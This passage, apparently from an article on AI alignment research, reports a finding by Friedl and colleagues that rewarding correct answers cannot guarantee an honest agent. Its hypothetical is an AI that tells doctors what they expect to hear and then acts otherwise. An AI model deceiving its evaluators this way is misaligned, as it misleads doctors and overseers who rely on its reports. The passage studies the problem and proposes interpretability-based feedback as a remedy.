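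The agent may not report its beliefs honestly either. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favour one agent over another that is equally capable, rewarding correct answers can't guarantee an honest agent, even if every reward during training is accurate. An AI that says what its evaluators would believe earns the same rewards as an honest one until it meets a case they would get wrong. For example, an AI with model B might tell doctors that treatment 1 works better with the drug because they expect to hear it, and then choose treatment 0. Friedl and colleagues suggest studying whether developers could base some of the feedback on interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings.
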